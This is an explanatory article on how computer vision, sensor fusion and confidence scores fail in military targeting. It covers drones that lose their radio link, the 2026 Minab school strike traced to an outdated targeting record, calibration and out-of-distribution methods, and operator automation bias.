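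When several sensors watch the same area, the system can show one vehicle as two. If a truck is moving at 15 metres a second and a drone's report is 2 seconds older than a radar's, the two reports will place the truck 30 metres apart unless the system corrects for the delay. Software that merges only reports within 25 metres of each other will show two trucks. An operator may then mistake a single vehicle for a group, or order a second strike on a truck that has already been destroyed, when people may have come to help the wounded. Raising the merging distance to 50 metres removes the duplicate, but the software may then show an army truck and an ambulance parked 40 metres away as one vehicle.

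Labels can also outlast their evidence. The fusion software labelled the farmer's truck a "possible launcher" because of a radio call from the same square kilometre. If analysts later trace the call to a house, the label should be removed, but that will happen only if the system has recorded which evidence supports which label. Many systems could store only the latest label and its score. A score of 0.4 from an hour ago looks the same on the screen as one from a second ago, unless the software lowers it with age or shows when the last supporting evidence came in.

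Tests that score each frame separately can't detect most of these failures. In the swap behind the wood, both boxes are in the right place and both carry the label "military truck", so the only error the test counts is the detector's earlier mistake about the farmer. Testers have to follow each identity through the whole video and count the swaps, breaks and duplicates. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception* adds that tests of trackers also need to account for delay, since ordinary accuracy misrepresents trackers in the same way as detectors.

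### When a drone loses its radio link

Track errors do the most harm when nobody can correct them. Pilots steer many small attack drones by radio, and jamming often cuts the link during the last part of the flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Once the link is lost, only software steers a drone that is following a marked object.

The software has to recognise that object from its appearance a moment earlier, which changes quickly. A truck that spans 40 pixels from 500 metres away spans 400 from 50 metres. If the software keeps comparing the video with the pilot's original picture, it may no longer recognise the truck. If it updates the picture as it flies, a small mistake in one frame becomes part of the picture it looks for in the next. When an ambulance passes in front of the truck, the updated picture can include more and more of the ambulance until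 the drone follows the ambulance instead.

Even perfect tracking only keeps the drone on the object the pilot chose. If the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the truck, moving at 15 metres a second, can drive another 300 metres and stop outside a clinic that the pilot never saw. The driver may climb out and surrender, or a family may walk up to the truck. The first Additional Protocol requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or is under special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Without the link, the pilot may not see that the situation has changed, and can't stop the drone even if he does.

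Forces have long used weapons they can't recall, including artillery shells. But a shell lands near the spot where the gunners aimed it, so they can check the area around it before they fire. A drone that follows a moving truck explodes wherever it reaches the truck, which may be somewhere its operators haven't checked.

If the drone loses the object and breaks off the attack, only the pilot has chosen a target. If it looks for something similar nearby instead, the software selects the new target, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon by SIPRI's definition. A short limit on flight without a link leaves less time for the scene to change. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The pilot can then watch and cancel the attack until the end, unless the cable snags or runs out.

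### The Minab school and its old record

Targeting errors can come from video that is seconds out of date or from database entries that have been wrong for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times.

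This was a planned attack on a fixed site, not one that a crew decided on while watching live video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who say the compound would have been a deliberate target, which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. No vision model is known to have misread the school. The strike went wrong because American forces used fast software to process a record that was years out of date.

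The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Builders had apparently finished the walls by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

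A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official targeting database, so the analyst's remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). People reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

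That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often update it by hand. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. One wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and a system that compares the two will find no conflict.

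Targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, which cites the *New York Times*. That would date the imagery to about 2019, after the walls and playground had appeared in commercial pictures. If the military's image was as sharp as those pictures, it already showed a school, and the greater problem was its old classification. Someone checking the coordinates on a picture labelled "naval facility" may overlook signs of a school, such as painted lines in the yard.

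The classification may well have been correct when someone entered it. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the IRGC facility beside the school, was over ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This order is sensible for tracking location, because a launcher can leave in minutes, but a building can change hands or purpose without moving. If 1% of sites did so each year (an invented rate), about 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old entries would be wrong.

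The military had the same problem in the mid-2010s, when some of its targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the military set out to update several thousand targets there, and updating the critical ones alone took more than a year.

### How the school passed review

Staff had much less time to finalise targets before the attack on Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault had reduced the time available. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how each one served the operation's objectives. With the Maven Smart System, much of that work took several minutes.

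The site still went through several stages of review, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six reviewers each had an independent 90% chance of catching a mistake, only one mistake in a million would get past all of them. But if they all trust the same record, their checks are not independent, and six reviewers may catch no more mistakes than one would. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC naval facility will correctly conclude from this that it is a lawful target, and a launch crew will correctly enter its coordinates, even if the record is wrong.

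Target vetting is a separate, optional step that tests the intelligence itself by examining new imagery and any disagreement over what a site is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether the command used this optional process.

Civilian-protection staff could have provided another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. They include mapping the civilians around a target, and a school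 that operated openly would have been easy to find. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have led to a warning.

Accounts differ on whether the software gave a warning. According to the CNN report that Aydogan relays, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that records needed rechecking, and commanders in a hurry disregarded them. Bloomberg's sources say some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, a form of automation bias. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and the people working in another assumed a person or another program had dealt with them. If CNN is right, though, better detection of old records would not have been enough, because the commanders already knew that many were old.

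### Whether people or software were at fault

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software was to blame for the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some users had thought Maven already did this. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

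Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photos and build target lists. He argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since even an internet search could have prevented it, and reports that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

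Such a comparison would probably have picked up the new walls, but it would also have picked up new sheds and car parks at other sites. If it had flagged 400 of 1,000 sites and an analyst had needed ten minutes for each, the checks would have taken about 67 hours, or less than seven hours for a team of ten. Even a rushed campaign could have found time for that, provided it had recent images of every site and the team looked at what the buildings were for.

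Albergotti is right that the original mistake was human, but his March 2026 article predates the reports that personnel relied on Maven to catch old data. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Yet the school's entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Software can work as intended and still help a bad record get through by letting people approve targets faster than they can check them.

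Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### The death toll and the unreleased report

The number of dead remains uncertain. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Iran's state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total for children and adults together, and a later count by the Minab prosecutor is 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Some of the disagreement may come from people using the figure 168 to mean different things. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June and more than 150 in September.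 Sources also disagree on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility.

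The Pentagon's investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Cohen reported in July that the military had not ordered the usual last stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources objected that the military could have done both at the same time. They also said that Central Command had shared what the investigators learned with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake.

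As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released the report. Its officials intended to hold it until at least after the November midterm elections but had not made a final decision on the date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing.

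## What a confidence score means and when it misleads

An operator who sees "military truck, 0.81" will probably read the number as an 81% chance that the label is right. That reading is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 81% of the labels it scores at 0.81 are right. A model can be calibrated in one place but not in another.

### How a detector computes a score

A detector that scores each class separately usually turns the network's raw score for a class, which can be any positive or negative number, into a confidence score with the sigmoid function:

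$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function converts any raw score $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 1.45 becomes the truck's 0.81. The conversion does not depend on how often the detector has been right about trucks.

Detectors also differ in what the score means. Some versions of YOLO multiply two numbers, one for whether the box contains any object and one for the class, so a score of 0.81 may be 0.9 times 0.9. Other detectors learn to output the expected overlap (IoU) between the predicted box and the true one, so a score of 0.81 is closer to an estimate of that overlap than to the probability that the label is right.

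Training pushes scores towards probabilities but often makes them too high. For each training example, software typically computes a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score for the correct class. With unlimited data, true probabilities would give the lowest average penalty. If seven in ten blurry patches of a certain kind are army trucks, for example, the best score for "army truck" on those patches is 0.7. Real training sets are limited, though, and a large network can end up labelling nearly every training image correctly. It can then easily reduce the penalty by raising its scores. Raising the score for a correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The scores can therefore climb towards 1 even if the network still mislabels three in ten new images. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, cites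 the 2017 conclusion of Chuan Guo and colleagues that deep networks are systematically overconfident.

Background fills most of every picture, so a detector could learn to report nothing. To prevent this, developers often leave out many background examples in training or give them less weight. This changes the mix of objects and background that the network learns from, which also changes its confidence scores.

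### Measuring calibration error

To check calibration, testers group detections by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. If 100 detections all score 0.9 and 90 are correct, those scores are calibrated. If only 60 are correct, the scores are 0.3 too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over all bands, with each band weighted by its share of the detections:

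$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the same detector also raised 300 alerts that scored 0.6, and 180 of them were correct. Confidence matches accuracy in that band, so only the 100 alerts that scored 0.9 add to the ECE, which is 100/400 × 0.3, or 0.075. The ECE is this low even though four in ten of the alerts that scored 0.9 are wrong, and an operator who works down a ranked list starts with those alerts.

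ECE also depends on where the tester draws the bands, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that fixed bands can bias it substantially. Suppose 100 alerts score 0.9 and 60 are correct, while another 100 score 0.5 and 80 are correct. If each group has its own band, the score and the share of correct alerts differ by 0.3 in both bands, so the ECE is 0.3. If one wide band covers both groups, the average score and the share of correct alerts are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

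Even a detector with perfect calibration can be useless. On the test range, where one object in five was a target, a program that gave every object a score of 0.2 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish targets from other objects. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for a target, 0 for anything else). Lower is better, and this program gets 0.16. Another detector might give 0.9 to 20 objects in every 100, of which 18 are targets, and 0.025 to the other 80, of which 2 are targets. It would be just as well calibrated, but its Brier score would be about 0.04.

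### Inaccurate boxes and objects without a score

A detection can have the right label but a badly placed box, so whether a score is calibrated depends on how much the tester requires the box to overlap the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Suppose 100 detections score 0.9 and all have the right label, but 90 reach an IoU of 0.5 and only 60 reach 0.75. The scores are calibrated if the tester requires an IoU of 0.5, but they are 0.3 too high if the tester requires 0.75. The looser standard is enough for a crew that wants to know where to look, but software that turns the box into coordinates needs the stricter one. A display that shows only "0.9" suits at most one of these uses.

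Objects the detector misses have no score, so they don't affect the expected calibration error (ECE). If a detector raises 10 alerts, each with a score of 0.9, in an area with 100 army trucks, and 9 of the alerts are correct, its calibration is perfect even though it missed 91 trucks.

For the same reason, a commander can't learn from a detector how likely a courtyard is to be empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate this from the scores of two common detectors. For regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99, almost the worst possible value. The best correction cut it to 0.002 for regions of that size, but on regions of other sizes the error returned to roughly its original level.

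The size of an area can greatly affect the estimated chance that someone is in it. Suppose software gives each pixel of an empty courtyard a 0.1% chance of belonging to a person and treats the pixels as independent. The chance that all 5,000 pixels are empty is then $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%, so the software would rate the courtyard as almost certainly occupied. An ordinary detector that draws no boxes there gives the impression that the courtyard is empty, but doesn't provide a probability that it is.

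### The US Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program that had done well under perfect conditions, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first used data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. When it was given data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Yet Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

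His remark can mean that the average score was 0.9, which is 0.65 higher than the accuracy and more than twice the gap in the band of 100 alerts. It can also mean that the program gave high scores to 90% of its answers. In that case, at least 65% of its answers were both wrong and highly scored, since only 25% were right.

These are a general's round figures, and the article doesn't give the number of images tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the angle may not explain the whole drop. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue the work. The test is too old for its 25% figure to indicate how accurate current detectors are. But the mismatch between score and accuracy is still a problem, and researchers have since measured it under controlled conditions.

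### Why scores can stay high when accuracy falls

A network can give a high confidence score to an image unlike any in its training data, because the raw score depends on how strongly the image shows the features that the network associates with a class. Glare on a shed roof, for example, may produce exaggerated versions of some of a truck's features. If that doubles the raw score from 2 to 4, the confidence score rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

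In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite and aerial pictures. They took 16 image models, most of them pretrained on large collections of pictures, and gave each a simple final layer to classify whole pictures. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test pictures at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear pictures to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Calibration error averaged below 0.04 on clear pictures but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the models at the heaviest level of cloud. Motion blur did less damage, but almost every model became overconfident under cloud, noise and blur alike.

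A model's calibration on clear pictures barely predicted its calibration under cloud. At the third level of cloud, the correlation between the models' two calibration rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A force that picked the best-calibrated model from good-weather tests would be choosing almost at random for bad weather.

The models pretrained on satellite and aerial images did worse than those pretrained mainly on everyday photographs. At the third level of cloud, their average calibration error was 0.400, compared with 0.241 for the photograph models. The satellite and aerial models' internal features changed less as the picture got worse, which may be why their confidence scores stayed high, though Lehmann and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. The experiment used simulated damage and whole-picture labels, and the researchers trained only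 the final layer of each model. Detectors that a force has fully trained for its own cameras might do better.

Real changes in the data have a similar effect. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network that learned to read digits from two collections of images had about ten times the calibration error on a third. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a detector in new surroundings may be overconfident or may give low scores to correct detections, and that which error it makes can depend on the object's class, size or position in the image.

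### Correcting the scores

Engineers can correct confidence scores or attach warnings to them in several ways, but militaries have been slow to adopt these methods. Moore (2023) wrote in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* that most vision systems near the fighting included no measure of uncertainty. He gave no count, and this may have changed since.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number $T$ before converting it to a confidence score. With two classes, a confidence score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence score of 0.75. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the confidence scores best fit labelled images that they kept out of training. Temperature scaling never changes the label the system assigns, because the class with the highest score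 stays the highest.

The same $T$ applies to every score, so it may fit some bands badly. Turning a score of 0.9 into 0.6, as the 100 alerts require, takes a $T$ of about 5.4, which would also turn 0.99 into 0.70. If detections that scored 0.99 were correct 95% of the time, no single $T$ would suit both bands.

The larger problem is that $T$ is fitted on old images. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clear pictures, much as a force would before a deployment. At the third level of cloud, applying $T$ raised the satellite models' calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 and the general models' from 0.241 to 0.251. The scores had needed little correction on the clear pictures, so $T$ changed them little under cloud.

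A temperature fitted on images from one place can make scores more misleading in another. If a network is underconfident on the labelled images, the best $T$ is below 1, which pushes scores towards the extremes. With $T = 0.8$, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.94. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and used them on another. The calibration error did not consistently improve, and the scores of wrong answers rose systematically.

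Newer methods try to fit the correction to the conditions, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes what some of them assume. Engineers can randomly distort their labelled images before choosing $T$, but this helps only if the distortions resemble what the camera will see. They can train software to predict the right $T$ for each setting, which requires labelled images from many settings. They can also adjust $T$ for each image according to how far its features lie from those of known images. This needs no labels from the new setting, but few tests have used real changes in conditions rather than artificially degraded images.

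Another approach gives more weight to the old labelled images that look most like the new ones. If 10% of the old images were hazy and 50% of the new ones are, each old hazy image counts five times. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states the two conditions this requires. First, the old images must include some of every kind that occurs now, so weighting can't help with snow if none of the old images has snow in it. Second, a given image must have the same chance of showing a truck as before.

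Developers can also build calibration into training instead of adding it afterwards, but this isn't clearly better. A systematic comparison of detectors, summarised in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, found that well-designed corrections after training can outperform calibration methods used during training. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that two training methods designed for two-dimensional boxes struggled to improve the calibration of detectors that draw three-dimensional ones, even when conditions did not change.

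### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, each from a different random start. The system averages their scores. If five networks give a blurry shape 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 for "army truck", the average is 0.65, whereas an operator using a single network might have seen 0.95. The wide spread of scores is also a warning that the label may be wrong.

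This works as long as the networks make different mistakes. But they usually learn from the same images, and if those images include no trucks in snow, all five networks may misidentify a snow-covered shed in the same way, each with a confidence score of 0.9.

In the cloud experiment, ensembles of five reduced the calibration error somewhat at the third level, but much of it remained. For one satellite model, the ensemble cut the error by 0.026 at the third level but increased it by 0.027 at the fifth. This was a weak form of the method, because the five members differed only in the network's final layer. Five complete networks would probably disagree more often, but they would also need about five times the computing power, which a small drone could hardly provide.

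Lehmann and colleagues also tried a different final layer, a Gaussian process, which represents a range of possible answers instead of one. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often a force expects heavy cloud.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Engineers can leave the confidence score as it is and separately check whether an image resembles the training data. This check, called out-of-distribution detection, computes a familiarity score for each image and flags any image that scores below a threshold.

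One common check measures distance. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, $f$. Engineers record the average features $\mu$ of each known class and how widely the features usually vary in each direction, which they store in a matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image from a class is

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image is from known examples in units of their usual variation. If known trucks typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and 10 in another, a new image 5 units away is very unusual in the first direction and ordinary in the second. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that a few odd training images can stretch the recorded variation in some directions, so unfamiliar objects that differ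 from known ones in those directions look normal. Their method shrinks the recorded variation in the direction of each new image as it arrives.

Developers can also show the network examples of unfamiliar things during training and teach it to give them low scores. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, refined this by letting the network retain some of what it had learned about similarity, such as that a school bus is closer to a truck than to a cat. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that also got through was 0.6 to 9 percentage points lower than with the standard method, depending on the image collection and how different the unfamiliar images were. Like an "unknown" class, the approach depends on training examples that resemble what will turn up later.

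A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also flags the other 5%. If a day's footage contains 10,000 familiar objects, that is 500 false warnings. Another limitation is that researchers developed both methods for classifying whole images. In a detector, the unfamiliar object may be a small part of the image that never gets a box, so the methods may have nothing to check.

A warning that an object is unfamiliar doesn't reliably show whether the detector has labelled it correctly. A truck with painted stripes may set off the warning even though its label is right. A farmer's army-surplus truck wouldn't set it off, even if the detector mislabels it as a military vehicle, because it looks exactly like the army trucks in the training data.

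### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose engineers want that to happen 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on, note the score it gave the correct label in each, and find the tenth-lowest of those scores. If that score is 0.3, then for each new object the system lists every label that scores at least 0.3.

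If the truck on the country road scored 0.55 for "military truck", 0.38 for "farm lorry" and 0.07 for "car", the system would list "military truck or farm lorry". This is less convenient than one label, but it shows the operator that the truck could still be a farm lorry.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{correct label is in the set}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the engineers accept, here 0.1. It holds for any network, however badly calibrated, because the argument uses only ranks. Put the new object together with the 99 examples, and order all 100 by the score of the correct class. If the new object is no different from the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The set leaves out the correct label only if the object lands in the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time.

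The crucial assumption is that the new object is no different from the other 99, a property called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the 100 objects would make the data no more or less likely. If the 99 examples come from summer and the new object stands in snow, its correct class is more likely to score near the bottom. If the correct class scored below 0.3 for 40% of objects in snow, the sets would contain the right label for only 60% of them, while the stated rate would still be 90%. Video can also break the assumption, because 99 frames of one truck provide little information about the next truck.

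Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all objects. If ambulances make up 2% of them, the sets could leave out "ambulance" every time one appears and still reach 90% overall, as long as they include the correct label for about 92% of other objects. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class, but then they need enough labelled examples of ambulances. If an object's class isn't on the system's list, the set can never contain the correct label.

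Versions of the method for changed conditions reweight the old examples, as the corrections for haze do, so they too need old examples of every kind that appears now. Labelling 99 new examples from the snow would be a simpler way to restore the guarantee, if somebody could find out what those objects really were.

### Leaving doubtful cases to a person

A system can also abstain when the score is low, giving no label and leaving the decision to a person. Suppose a network is right about 84 of 100 objects and abstains on the ten with the lowest scores. If eight of those ten are errors, the network is right about 82 of the remaining 90, or 91%. If errors are no more common among those ten than among the rest, its accuracy stays at about 84% despite the person's extra work.

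In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, dropping the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy less as cloud thickened, and under heavy cloud it didn't help at all. Under heavy sensor noise, it slightly reduced accuracy for some models because the dropped answers were right a little more often than the rest. This kind of abstention relies on low scores to find errors, so it fails when wrong answers have high scores.

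A detector also needs to show on the screen when it abstains. If it removes the box, an uncertain truck detection looks the same as an empty field.

### Estimating performance without labels

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both require a measure of how well the detector performs in its current surroundings, and the direct way to get one is to check its output against labeled footage. Nobody labels footage in the middle of a battle, so several research groups have tried to estimate performance from the detector's own output.

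Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, used the boxes that detectors normally discard to estimate mAP. Many detectors first put several overlapping boxes on the same spot, then keep the one with the highest score. If the kept box and the discarded ones around it all have high scores, the detection is usually right. If the kept box has a low score and the discarded boxes closely agree with it, there is often no object there. The researchers learned how these patterns relate to mAP from damaged copies of labelled traffic pictures, then estimated mAP on batches of 250 pictures without using the labels.

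The typical error in estimated mAP was 4.6 percentage points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the best of five rival methods. The true mAP in the damaged sets ranged from almost 0 to about 40%, so an engineer could still tell a detector at 35% from one at 15%, but hardly one at 25% from one at 20%. The error grew as the damage got worse, which is when a warning matters most.

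Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, altered each picture in several ways and measured how well the detector's boxes agreed across the copies. They report more than 90% congruence with three measures that require labels, including F1, which combines precision and recall. Boxes that shift between copies are a good sign that something is wrong. But a boulder shaped like a truck may get the same box in every copy, and a truck that the detector misses in every copy produces no disagreement.

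*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) describes a way to estimate a detector's performance from a single picture. The researchers, from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for optronics, damaged labelled photographs in 17 ways, including blur, fog and noise, and recorded how well a small person-detection network performed on each kind. They then trained a second network to use the detector's internal features to predict its recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold. The average error of the predicted precision-recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a fixed guess based on average behaviour.

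This monitor also set the threshold for each picture. Over 18 conditions, the average F1 rose from 0.641 with a threshold chosen on undamaged pictures to 0.660 with the monitor. The best threshold for each condition would give 0.662. A single lower threshold for all pictures reached 0.654, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require the monitor.

Recall rose from 51% to 57%, but false alarms rose from 148 to 327 per 1,000 pictures. F1 does not reflect which kind of error does more harm, so the threshold that maximises it may be quite wrong for a targeting cell.

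The monitor can also be used to maximize recall within a limit on false alarms. With a limit of 100 false alarms per 1,000 pictures, its uncorrected predictions broke the limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After Becker and colleagues adjusted it with labelled pictures, it stayed within the limit in all 18 and found 46% of the people, compared with 44% for a cautious fixed threshold. They warn that its estimates are least reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A monitor trained on fog and blur may miss the effect of a new paint scheme.

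### How much a few fresh labels can tell

Checking a handful of alerts by hand can expose bad scores. Suppose analysts check ten alerts that scored 0.9, each for a different object, and find that four are wrong. If the scores were calibrated, four or more errors in ten would occur about 1.3% of the time. If analysts check 100 such alerts and 60 are correct, the true share of correct alerts at that score is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to choose a better threshold.

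Moore proposes that soldiers routinely collect and label pictures where the detector is doing badly, retrain it and redeploy it. The labels have to come from better evidence than the detector had, such as a closer pass by another drone, because an analyst who looks at the same 800 pixels may also mistake the farmer's truck for a military one.

Estimating how many targets a detector misses takes far more checking. In the example with 20 military vehicles among 10,000 objects, a detector with 90% recall misses 2 vehicles, which are among the nearly 9,900 objects that raised no alert. If its recall dropped to 50%, it would miss 10. An analyst who examined 1,000 of those objects at random would expect to find 0.2 missed vehicles at 90% recall and 1 at 50%, so finding none would barely help the analyst tell which detector the force had.

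## Keeping the operator informed of how sure the system is

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if the operator gives it the right weight. Operators can accept wrong alerts if they rely on the system too much, or ignore correct ones if they rely on it too little.

### Relying on a system too much or too little

Researchers call over-reliance "automation bias" or "misuse", and under-reliance "algorithm aversion" or "disuse". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by accepting the label "military truck" on the farmer's truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Some staff reportedly made this error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

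Under-reliance can do as much harm. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A frightened crew can misread a display without meaning to overrule it, so this isn't a clear case of distrust. But it shows that a correct output doesn't prevent harm if the operators don't use it.

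Both errors also lead operators to divide their attention badly. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* points out that operators leave a system unattended for too long when they trust it too much, and neglect other tasks to supervise it when they trust it too little. Someone watching four drone feeds can make both mistakes in one shift, by rechecking every detection on one feed and forgetting another.

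### How false alarms, good records and deadlines change people's behaviour

Frequent false alarms make people more likely to ignore the system. In the earlier example of 20 military vehicles among 10,000 objects, the middle threshold gave 118 alerts a day, of which 18 were correct. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes almost ten hours. An operator on an eight-hour shift has time for 96, so they must either hurry or skip the other 22, which would include about three real vehicles if chosen at random. After a run of false alarms, it is reasonable to expect the next alert to be false too. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 18 vehicles that the system had correctly flagged.

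A good record makes operators less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. To take invented figures, suppose 20% of a system's recommendations are wrong and a wary operator catches nine in ten of those errors, so 2% of all recommendations are errors that get through. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 4%, but the operator now hardly ever sees a mistake and catches only four in ten. Errors that get through rise to 2.4% of recommendations, even though the software has improved. Vigilance may not fall that far in practice, but testing only the software wouldn't show a force how far it falls.

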